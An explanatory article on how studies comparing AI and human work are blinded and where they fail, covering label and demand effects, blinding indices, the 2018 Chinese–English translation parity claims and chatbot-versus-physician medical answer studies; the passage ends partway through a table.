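# Blinding, contaminated judges and demand effects in studies that compare AI and human work

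## How a blind comparison works and how it fails

In a blind comparison of AI and human work, people judge examples of both without knowing which is which. Researchers use this method where no answer key exists. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam, but whether a translation reads well, or one letter of advice is more helpful than another, depends on what readers think. The readers are blinded because they may think differently of something if they know a machine wrote it.

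Blinding comes from medicine. In a placebo-controlled trial, patients take either a drug or a dummy pill without being told which, because a patient who expects to improve may report improvement whatever the pill contains. AI studies have adopted blinding unevenly. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review, covered 142 studies in which people evaluated language models (AI systems that produce text). Only 41 explicitly reported blinding. Another 20 used judges who knew the source, and 80 did not report whether the judges knew.

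### One study from start to finish

Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether a chatbot could answer tenants' questions as well as its own advisers do. A researcher picks fifty questions and collects an answer to each from an adviser and from the chatbot. The researcher deletes names and signatures, puts the answers in random order and asks a panel of housing lawyers to mark each one from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, the lawyers instead see both answers to a question and pick the better one. If the chatbot gets the higher average mark, or wins clearly more than half of the pairs, the researcher concludes that its answers are better. The design is cheap, and good if done well, but errors can enter at each step.

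A blind comparison can fail because of the human comparator, which is the human work that the AI's work is compared with, including who produced it and under what conditions. If advisers rush through fifty answers at the end of a shift, a chatbot's win over them doesn't show that it would beat the advice a tenant would get at an appointment. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians rated answers to clinical questions from three AI systems and one human source. The human answers came from researchers trained in literature reviews, who had to search by hand, so beating them is weak evidence that an AI system would beat a specialist.

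*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison. People with this disorder fixate on flaws in their appearance that others can barely see. Each treatment plan in the study consisted of ten graded exercises for an invented patient. Two specialists wrote the human plans from the same patient descriptions that the AI model GPT-5 received, and a third reviewed them. The team did not tell the writers that it would compare their plans with an AI's.

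Deleting the names may not be enough to blind the judges. A tell is a feature of an output, such as length, layout or stock phrasing, that reveals or seems to reveal its source. If half of the answers to the tenants open with a line of sympathy and continue in bullet points, the lawyers will probably have worked out by the tenth answer which ones the AI wrote. Unblinding happens when judges work out the source without being told, as they probably did in the best-known comparison of chatbot and physician answers. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a 2026 checklist for appraising medical studies of this kind, warns about this and advises authors to verify their blinding, for example by asking the judges whether they could identify the AI's answer.

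Researchers can remove some clues to who wrote a text before the judges see it. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues asked eight urologists to read 60 research abstracts, a quarter written by the papers' human authors and the rest by three AI models. The team gave every abstract the same four headings and told the models to write 230 to 250 words, but 35 of the 45 AI abstracts exceeded the limit, so length remained a possible clue. In *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026), a cardiologist edited the answers of seven language models to match the style of five physicians, cutting disclaimers and conversational filler but leaving the clinical content alone. After such editing, the judges no longer see exactly what a chatbot user would see, and an editor who knows the source can influence the result.

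Judges may also respond to something that nobody thought to remove. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned about half of them that software would scan their text for AI. Judges then saw pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The question had no correct answer because both writers had used the same chatbot. Judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although the two sets of texts did not differ in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other feature that Tabach measured. This evidence is weak because the 1,999 verdicts concerned only 41 texts and the significance test treated every verdict as independent, so a few unusual pieces could account for the whole gap.

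An order effect is a change in judgment caused by which item, or which question, comes first. A lawyer may mark generously at the start and grow stricter, or may favour whichever answer appears on the left. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which each item comes early for some judges and late for others. A single random order does not achieve this. Hack and colleagues shuffled their 60 abstracts once and gave all eight urologists the same sequence, so any advantage of position stayed with the same abstracts. Their urologists also guessed the author of each abstract before they rated its quality. Someone who has just ticked "AI" is then rating a text they have, in effect, labelled. Jonathan and colleagues asked for guesses only after all the ratings were in.

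Finally, a blind comparison can fail because a judge is contaminated, meaning that the verdict is not independent. The judge may be a person who uses AI to do the judging, an AI related to the system it is judging, or anyone with a stake in the result. For example, a busy lawyer might paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology* (2023), the researchers asked their thirteen specialist reviewers not to use the internet or AI-detection software. This was a sensible precaution, but it relied on the reviewers to comply.

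### What judges think the study is for

Judges also have ideas about what the researcher hopes to find. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described this problem in psychology. When Orne's group asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" In a related trial, the group gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and left the room. After five and a half hours, participants were still working and the experimenter gave up. Others kept going for hours even though a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. These trials were informal, with three or four people to a group, but Orne's interpretation has lasted. It holds that people in experiments want to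 be useful, and that a "good subject" tries to work out the hypothesis and help confirm it.

Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants. These include the recruitment notice, campus rumour, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. A demand effect is the resulting change in participants' answers or behaviour when they guess what the study is looking for. If the charity's invitation to the lawyers is headed "Can AI close the advice gap?", some of them may give higher marks to answers they suspect are from AI.

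Judges who guess which work the experimenter favours may also mark it down. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the study's purpose without making it obvious, and that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants tend to overcorrect in trying to be honest. Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed the purpose is not a reliable check, because admitting it would spoil the data and neither side wants that. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". It is unclear how often any of this changes results, and Tabach cites later work in which awareness of the hypothesis did not alter behaviour.

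One defence is a cover story that hides the involvement of AI. *AI in the Hot Seat* told its 30 evaluators that the study compared twelve trainee doctors, and never mentioned AI. Jonathan and colleagues told their raters that trainees had written the plans. Judges who don't know that AI is involved have no reason to look for signs of it or to take sides. But they still have a belief about the source, and they may be lenient if they think it is a trainee. In Jonathan and colleagues' study, at least 95% of the marks on every scale were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little room for a difference to show. The story applied equally to both sides, so it could not directly favour either, but it could have helped to hide a gap between them.

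### Separating the work from the label

If the researcher had left the names on, the lawyers' marks would combine two effects. The output effect is how much the work itself changes the ratings when the stated source is held fixed. The label effect is how much the stated source changes the ratings when the work is held fixed. To separate them, the researcher needs false labels as well as true ones, so that some lawyers see the chatbot's answers under an adviser's name and some see the advisers' answers under the chatbot's. That gives four combinations of actual and stated source. The average marks in this table are invented.

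| Actual source | Stated source: AI | Stated source: human | Label effect (human label minus AI label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Human | 5.5 | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Output effect (AI minus human) | +0.5 | +0.5 | |

In each column, the chatbot's answers score half a point higher than the advisers'. In each row, the same answers score a full point higher when labelled human. A study with honest labels would fill only two of the four cells, the AI answers labelled AI (6.0) and the human answers labelled human (6.5). It would wrongly report that the advisers won by half a point, because its result is the output effect minus the label effect (0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5).

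In real studies, a label rarely affects both sets of answers equally. A human name might add two points to the AI's answers and nothing to the advisers', in which case the researcher has to report the label effect separately for each row. The table also shows how unblinding affects a study without labels. Lawyers who correctly guess the source mark the answers as if they were labelled, so their marks move back towards those in the two honestly labelled cells.

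*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) used a larger version of this design. It presented financial advice in three styles (AI, expert and online community) and randomly assigned each participant to see correct labels, no labels or wrong labels. It rotated the wrong labels so that no style always carried the same false one, and the advice so that every scenario appeared in every style.

Label effects can be large. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, participants who had correctly identified their assigned label gave an average overall evaluation of 3.90 under a human label and 3.14 under an AI label. The control group's average was 3.02. The human label seems to have raised evaluations, with little sign that the AI label lowered them.

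### Measuring whether the blinding held

After the marking is over, the researcher can ask the lawyers to guess who wrote each answer. A blinding index turns those guesses into a number: 0 if they are no better than chance, 1 if they are always right, −1 if they are always wrong. The version that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2004 is the most useful here. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the formula, which applies separately to each arm of a trial (in this setting, to the AI's outputs and to the human ones):

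index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

When judges must choose, they can't answer "don't know", so every guess is either right or wrong. If p is the share of right guesses, the index is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Suppose the lawyers correctly identify 75% of the chatbot's answers. The index is then 0.5, the same as if they recognised half of the answers for certain and tossed a coin for the rest.

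When judges may decline to guess, the index is 2p − 1 among those who did guess, multiplied by the share who guessed. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans, each with a first measurement by either an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound technician), and then guessed which it was. They were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and unsure 1,520 times. Among the guesses, p is 0.57 and 2p − 1 is 0.14. Including the unsure answers lowers the index to 0.08, and He and colleagues reported 0.075 and 0.088 for the two arms. They had removed one clue beforehand by having the AI mark up a single heartbeat, though it could have marked up all of them. A similar trial with brain scans of newborns, *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025),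 had 407 right guesses, 378 wrong and 734 unsure, which gives an index of about 0.02. Figures for prose should be higher, because a traced outline of a heart chamber has few stylistic features to recognise.

An older index, which James and colleagues published in 1996, runs from 0 for complete unblinding to 1 for complete blinding and gives "don't know" answers the most weight. It also equals 1 when every guess is wrong, so it cannot identify judges who misread what they see.

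Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a "don't know" answer. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (2012) describes the worry that it may be a cautious answer from someone who has a view but wants to appear balanced. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* (2011) reports on 26 patients in a surgical trial. When those who had said "don't know" had to choose, the index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one arm and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With thirteen patients in each arm, a few answers can shift the index that much, which is a reason to distrust an index from a small study.

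Researchers commonly treat a blinding index between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, a convention that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe as ad hoc. In one of their worked examples, 100 people in an arm guess and split exactly evenly, which gives an index of 0 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.20. A dozen judges who each make one guess can hardly establish that the blinding held.

Blinding needs to be measured in both arms of a trial, because the result from one arm can mislead. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues cite an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed so, giving that arm a blinding index of 1. Taken alone, that index would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, so belief was nearly the same in both groups and could not explain much of a difference between them.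 Trialists call this pattern "wishful thinking". *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) found in simulations that it biases results about as little as random guessing does.

Something equivalent happened when the urologists judged AI abstracts. They could scarcely tell Claude's abstracts from human ones, taking Claude's for human work 60% of the time and the human abstracts 62% of the time. They leaned towards "human" for both, so Claude's index of about −0.20 is not by itself evidence that the model fooled them. They did not lean this way for the other two models, taking GPT-5.5's abstracts for human work 43% of the time and Gemini's 49%.

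### Why a high index is ambiguous

If the index is high in both arms, the judges could tell the sources apart. The lawyers may have recognised the chatbot's layout, in which case their marks may contain a label effect. Or they may have noticed that only one set of answers got the law right, and guessed the source from that. The marks may then be sound, because the lawyers saw the difference in quality before they guessed the source.

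Medical researchers have argued over this for decades, because patients guess their treatment from whether it works. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a 2026 drug trial, asked patients for the reasons behind their guesses. In the placebo group, two thirds guessed correctly and a fifth guessed wrongly, giving a blinding index of 0.46. Of the 26 who were right, 20 cited lack of improvement, either alone or together with few side effects. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who holds that in a successful trial "there should be unblinding through efficacy".

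Webster and colleagues describe a trial in which vitamin C appeared to help with colds. The vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet, so many patients knew which they were taking. The benefit disappeared among patients who had not worked it out. Taste is a tell in the strict sense because it has nothing to do with whether the pill works.

An earlier study by members of Jonathan's group compared plans by GPT-4 and by specialists for treating obsessive-compulsive disorder. Raters identified the AI's plan 67% to 94% of the time, which corresponds to an index between 0.34 and 0.88, and they rated the specialists' plans clearly higher. They may have recognised the AI's style and marked it down, or the AI's plans may have been worse and the raters could see it. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Webster and colleagues want trialists to ask people both what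 they guessed and why.

Looking only at the judges who guessed wrong can mislead, because guesses may depend on the outcome being measured. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, 2026) split participants in a trial of spinal manipulation for back pain by whether they had guessed their treatment correctly. Among those who guessed wrong, real manipulation beat the placebo by 3 points on a 100-point pain scale, well within the margin of error. Among those who guessed right, the difference was 27 points. Belief could account for nearly all of that difference, but so could the way participants guessed. If they guessed from how they felt, those who guessed right would mostly be treated patients who improved and placebo patients who did not, and this sorting alone would produce a large gap. Guesses in this trial did vary with how well people had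 responded. The vitamin C result is open to the same doubt, though less so, because taste gave patients a way to guess that did not depend on their colds.

Difficulties like these led the epidemiologist David Sackett to conclude that trialists should not test blinding. Sackett (2007), in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of "blinded" trials had tested it, and notes that CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, was about to drop its item on the subject. His main example was a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians could largely tell the two groups of patients apart. They suspected that sulfinpyrazone was the better drug, so they assumed that the patients who were doing well were taking it, but aspirin worked better. Webster and colleagues reply that the test was still informative,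 because beliefs that differ between the groups can distort a result even when they are mistaken.

The clinicians' mistake explains how an index can be strongly negative. Judges who cannot tell two sources apart will be right about half the time, so judges who are nearly always wrong must be detecting a difference and attaching the wrong names to it. Their marks are no more blind than those of judges who are always right, but the label effect now favours the other source. In the invented table, lawyers who mistook every chatbot answer for an adviser's, and vice versa, would give the chatbot 7.0 and the adviser 5.5, so the AI's true lead of half a point would appear as 1.5 points.

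In Jonathan and colleagues' study, three experts each looked at 18 pairs of plans, with one plan in each pair by GPT-5 and one by a specialist, and tried to pick the AI's. They were right in 17 of 54 choices, an index of −0.37. A habit of answering "human" cannot explain this, because every pair contained one plan of each kind. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the raters expected poor work from an AI and assumed the better-seeming plan was the specialist's. But two of the experts got 10 and 6 right out of 18, which is within the range of chance, and the third got one right. The AI's plan was also always at the top of the screen, so an expert with a habit of picking the lower plan would have got almost none right, even without detecting any difference between the plans. Because the team never swapped the positions, it can't tell that habit from a real misreading.

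## Machine translation: the 2018 claims of human parity

In March 2018, a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other teams had re-evaluated the same translations and found the human ones better. All of these comparisons were blind, so a lapse in blinding does not explain the first result. The later teams used different judges, showed them more of each text and separated out source material that had favoured the machine.

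### Microsoft's test

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) says a machine has achieved human parity on a given set of texts if there is no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for its translations and their scores for human ones. This standard is lenient, because a machine will also meet it if the test is too small or too crude to detect a real difference.

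The texts came from the 2017 test set of WMT, a yearly conference where research groups compare their translation systems. The judges were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. A judge saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation of it, with no surrounding text, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The translations came from six machine systems and three human sources, and the team added deliberately damaged ones to catch inattentive judges. Hassan and colleagues called the evaluation double-blind because the researcher who ran it had not built the systems and the builders could not see the human translations.

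The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. Those figures pool three rounds of judging on a single sample of sentences. The team also ran one round on each of three fresh samples, and the professional translation beat the same system by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was significant on its own. The team did not pool the fresh samples because that might have distorted how it standardised each judge's scores.

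The choice of human translation mattered far more. Hassan and colleagues distrusted WMT's official human translation, which contained known errors, and paid for a new one. The official translation scored 62.1 in the same test, 6.4 points below the new one, so the machine would have looked clearly superhuman against it.

### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators to compare pairs of translations that Microsoft had published. Four of them saw the Chinese source and judged which translation was more accurate. Four others saw only the English and judged which text was better written. All eight judged both single sentences and whole articles.

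On single sentences, the accuracy judges chose the machine 50% of the time and the human translator 41%. The difference was not significant, which agreed with the result from Microsoft's crowd workers. On whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, a significant preference. The judges who rated the English preferred the human translation for both sentences (51% to 32%) and articles (50% to 22%). Microsoft had asked only about meaning, so its test was unlikely to detect the machine's weaker English.

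One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", because the system translated each sentence separately and could not keep a name consistent. Judges who see isolated sentences in random order cannot notice that the name changes.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The sentence figures come from only two of the four accuracy judges, because the other two had also read articles containing some of the same sentences. On whole articles, the two judges whose sentence ratings were used chose the machine translation 36% of the time and the human one 49%. The shift therefore appears within the same people, but one of them accounts for most of it. Agreement was also poor, with two judges of the same article's accuracy giving the same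 verdict only 49% of the time.

### Chinese that began as English

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the original language of the 2,001 source sentences in the test set. Only half were first written in Chinese. The rest came from English articles that WMT's organisers had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. The sentences first written in Chinese did have a more varied vocabulary, with a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words.

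Five bilingual judges ranked the professional, Microsoft and Google Translate translations of each sentence. They worked through 49 articles in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores, with higher scores being better. For text originally written in Chinese, the professional translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's, at 1.94 to 1.20. For text originally written in English, the professional translation scored 0.77 and Microsoft's 1.06, but the difference was not significant.

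They then reanalysed the ratings that Microsoft had published. The professional translation led by about 5 points out of 100 among sentences first written in Chinese, and the lead was significant in a model of those sentences alone. The lead disappeared among the other sentences. This is the strongest evidence against the parity claim, because the judges, the question and the single-sentence format were all Microsoft's. It also complicates the explanation based on context, because crowd workers looking at single sentences could apparently detect some of the difference, although the two professionals in Läubli and colleagues' experiment, who also judged only text first written in Chinese, had not.

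### The judges and the translators

Two of Toral and colleagues' five judges were professional translators. The other three were language-technology researchers who spoke Chinese natively but had no translation qualifications. The professionals put the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's (2.25 against 1.20), while the researchers' gap was smaller and not significant (1.32 against 0.94). With so few people in each group, personal taste could account for some of the difference. But *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) supports it, finding that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from a model translation and to favour literal machine ones. Expert and lay readers also disagree about fiction.

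Toral and colleagues also asked native speakers to check the human translations. They found grammatical errors and mistranslations in Microsoft's set, including "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and suspected that the translator was inexperienced or that the text was a poorly corrected machine translation. The human lead might have been larger with a better translator.

For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, a joint follow-up by members of both teams, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) ordered a second professional translation from another agency, which revised it heavily for natural English. The revision seems to have made the translation less accurate. On whole articles, judges rated Microsoft's human translation more accurate than the new one by 64% to 27%. They rated the new one more accurate than the machine's by 50%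 to 41%, which was not a significant difference. On accuracy alone, the machine had roughly matched the new translation but not Microsoft's human one.

The table shows the human translation's lead over the machine under two versions of each design choice. Leads in points are percentage points of accuracy verdicts. The other leads are differences in Toral and colleagues' scores, so they cannot be compared with the leads in points.

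| Design choice | Version kinder to the machine | Version kinder to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Single sentences: −8 points | Whole articles: +15 points |
| Original language of the source text | English: −0.29 | Chinese: +0.74 |
| Judges | Non-experts: +0.38 | Professional translators: +1.05 |
| Human comparator | Heavily revised translation: +9 points | Microsoft's human translation: +15 points |

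### Why blinding did not help

Blinding does not help judges notice errors. In one article, Microsoft's system called a Hong Kong event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, in the next sentence, the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A judge who sees only the second sentence has little reason to object, especially without the Chinese source. When judges miss such errors, the human and machine translations get similar marks and the result moves closer to a tie, which Microsoft's definition counted as parity.

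In the 2020 follow-up, a bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences in context, with the translations shuffled to hide their origin. The co-author found at least one error in 118 sentences of the machine's version, 81 of Microsoft's human translation and 103 of a second human translation. Word order was wrong in 17 of the machine's sentences and one in Microsoft's human translation. Microsoft's own check of the same system had found incorrect words in under 8% of sentences, whereas the co-author found them in 57%. Microsoft's sample included easier text that was originally written in English, but much of such a wide gap must come from how strictly each checker read.

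In the later comparisons, trained judges who saw whole articles may have recognised the machine translations more easily, and professional translators have a stake in the result. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk stated that they assumed human translation was still superior. Nobody asked the judges to guess which translation was which, so there is no blinding index, and part of the preference for the human translations could be a label effect.

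Bias against machine output is unlikely to explain the whole preference for human translation. Getting a festival's name wrong is an error whether a person or a machine does it, and Microsoft's own crowd workers favoured the human translation when text originally written in English was excluded. The result also reversed for another language pair. In WMT's 2018 evaluation, an English-to-Czech system outscored the human translation, though the organisers warned against reading this as parity. In 2019 they used only texts first written in the source language and gave judges access to the surrounding document. The same system then lost to the human translation by a significant margin, and Läubli and colleagues note that the gap was widest when judges scored whole documents.

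### How researchers evaluate translation now

WMT now asks its judges to find errors as well as give scores. In its main method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), a judge reads a document, highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then scores each passage from 0 to 100. In a more detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, professional translators also assign each error to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and a formula turns the errors into a score. Marking errors requires judges to read closely and lets other people check their work. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) extends error annotation to several translations at once.

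Under these stricter conditions, human translation has fallen in the rankings. *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024) placed it in the top group, meaning that no system was significantly better, for 7 of 11 language pairs. The organisers knew that the human translation was poor for one of the other four, English to Hindi. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed it in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs, on texts partly selected for difficulty. Human translation came first for English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and for Japanese into Chinese. It tied with two systems for English into Korean. For English into Chinese, ten systems scored above it, the best by 88.4 to 82.1. Newer models have since replaced the systems in the 2025 test, so its results probably understate what machines can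 do now.

These results avoid Microsoft's main mistakes, since every source text was originally written in the source language and judges worked through documents in order. The quality of the human translations is still uncertain. Different agencies translated for different language pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that the translations may not have been checked the way a sworn or published translation would be.

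The judges' skill may also matter. For six of the 15 pairs, the judges were professional translators or, in two cases, a mix of translators and linguists. Human translation reached the top group in five of those six. For the other nine pairs, the judges were high-performing bilingual crowd workers or a university group that included researchers and students, and human translation reached the top group once. Two of the Czech pairs had only one judge. Skilled judges may be catching machine errors that others miss, as in 2018, or professionals may favour human work. The languages also differ, and machines are weaker in some of them, so we cannot tell from this split which explanation is right.

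A closer check of the English-to-Serbian results suggests that better judging would narrow some of the machines' leads but not remove them all. A researcher with experience of human translation found that the official judges had overlooked words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents. The human translation, which had come sixth, now looked comparable to two of the leading systems, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly better.

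## Chatbots and physicians answering medical questions

The best-known comparison of chatbot and physician answers is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, which Ayers, Poliak and colleagues published in April 2023. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians answer medical questions. They put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and showed health professionals its answer beside the one a physician had posted. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the chatbot's answers an average of 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians' answers.

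### Long answers and volunteer doctors

The team tried to hide the source of each answer by deleting phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" and presenting the answers in random order as response 1 and response 2. But the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. James Davenport, a computer scientist, commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that "length and style surely made it obvious in practice". Nobody asked the evaluators to guess the source, so there is no blinding index to show whether they could identify it.

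Length could have affected the result even if it did not reveal the source, because readers may like long answers for their own sake or mistake length for warmth. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longer half of the physicians' answers, the chatbot's share of the preferences fell to 71.4%, and against the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. These comparisons do not show what would happen at equal length, because the longest quarter of the physicians' answers starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. Physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care, so the fall may reflect effort as well as length. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five lay evaluators who did not know the source also preferred a chatbot's answers, and longer answers again tended to get higher ratings.

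In one of the published examples, someone had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the person to go to the emergency room if any of them appeared within 24 hours. The evaluators gave this answer a higher average rating for quality than the chatbot's (4.67 to 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy (4.67 to 2.33). In this case, the preference did not follow the quality of the information. The evaluators did not rate accuracy separately.

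The evaluators were also contaminated judges. Three people from a pool of five judged each question, and all five were coauthors of the paper with a stake in the result. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased the assessments. Good blinding would limit that bias, but the blinding was probably weak.

The comparison with these physicians limits the finding even if the evaluators were fair. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers in public, without medical records or a continuing relationship with the patient. Nello Cristianini, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that GPT is trained to exchange text, which is not the natural setting for a doctor. The study is good evidence that people who posted on the forum in October 2022 would have received fuller and kinder-sounding replies from ChatGPT, but weak evidence about the messages that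 doctors send to their own patients.

### A hospital's drug experts

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) tested the same model with almost the same blinding procedure and got the opposite result. They compared it with the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, which advises other clinicians on medicines. The centre's staff draft each reply and a senior physician approves it. A reply typically took 30 minutes to two hours. The team entered 70 consecutive queries from 2023 into ChatGPT-3.5, removed revealing phrases from the answers and showed them in random order to three evaluators: a resident in the first year of practice, a resident with four years' experience and a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years' experience. All three gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's a median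 of 2.

The team also asked the evaluators which answers came from the AI. The junior resident was right 69 times out of 70, and the other two were right every time. The junior resident's blinding index is therefore (69 − 1) ÷ 70, or 0.97, and the other two score 1. Each pair contained one answer of each kind, so identifying the chatbot's answer also identified the physician's. Krichevsky and colleagues called this "de facto unblinding". The chatbot's answers were again much longer, with a median of 186 words against 77, and the team thought the evaluators might have known about this pattern from the earlier study.

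Matching the length of the answers probably makes their source harder to identify. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to answer ten patients' questions in about as many words as the patients' healthcare provider had used. They offered 392 members of the public a bonus for identifying the source. Participants recognised 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the provider's, which gives blinding indices of 0.31 and 0.30. Length cannot account for the whole difference from Hannover, because these participants were laypeople who saw one answer to each question, whereas the Hannover evaluators had medical training and could compare two answers side by side.

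The Hannover evaluators knew which answers were the AI's, so the labels could have influenced their preferences. The errors they found are a better guide because other people can check them. The last column in this table shows the smallest possible number of pairs in which the evaluator preferred the physician's answer without finding a factual error in the chatbot's.

| Evaluator | Blinding index | Preferred the physician (of 70) | Errors found in physicians' answers | Errors found in chatbot's answers | Preferred the physician with no chatbot error found |
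|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior resident | 0.97 | 69 | 4 | 32 | at least 37 |
| Senior resident | 1.00 | 68 | 5 | 23 | at least 45 |
| Specialist | 1.00 | 70 | 12 | 39 | 31 |

(The error columns count answers with at least one error.)

All three evaluators found several times as many faulty answers from the chatbot as from the physicians, but they disagreed about which answers were faulty. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.486, below the team's minimum of 0.667. They disagreed partly because evaluators sometimes counted missing information as an error. The evaluators also knew whose answer they were checking, and may have searched the chatbot's answers more suspiciously.

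The worst mistakes can be identified without judging style. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended monitoring a class of anticoagulants with a blood test that is unsuitable for them. The worst errors that Krichevsky and colleagues found in the physicians' answers were omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. They also cite a separate study of 50 drug queries in which 38% of ChatGPT's answers were false, which is within the range that their own evaluators found.

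The finding that ChatGPT-3.5 was less accurate than the drug information centre therefore holds. The near-unanimous preference is harder to interpret, because in 31 to 45 or more of the 70 pairs the evaluators must have had a reason other than a factual error in the chatbot's answer. The physicians' answers may have been more complete or better suited to the patient, which the evaluators were told to consider, or the evaluators may have marked down answers they recognised as ChatGPT's. The chatbot was also at somewhat of a disadvantage because it received the queries in German, with unexplained abbreviations and sometimes no clear question.

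Judges who know the source do not always favor the human answers. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study of a similar advice service, in which unblinded evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' for 39 of 49 queries.

As in the Reddit study, the Hannover evaluators were authors of the paper. Krichevsky and colleagues defended this by saying that the work needed the evaluators' expertise and that leaving them off the paper would have been misleading. That is a reason to credit them as authors, but it does not explain why the team could not use outside specialists as judges. Several of the paper's authors also worked at the medical school that ran the advice service.

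### Switching the labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured the output effect and the label effect separately. They drew 65 questions at random from the Reddit study. Each online participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled each answer as written by a physician or by a chatbot, and the label was false for about half of the participants. The table gives the average empathy ratings, with the number of participants in brackets.

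| Actual source | Stated source: chatbot | Stated source: physician | Label effect (physician label minus chatbot label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 (246) | 3.65 (475) | +0.35 |
| Physician | 2.33 (230) | 2.58 (503) | +0.25 |
| Output effect (chatbot minus physician) | +0.97 | +1.07 | |

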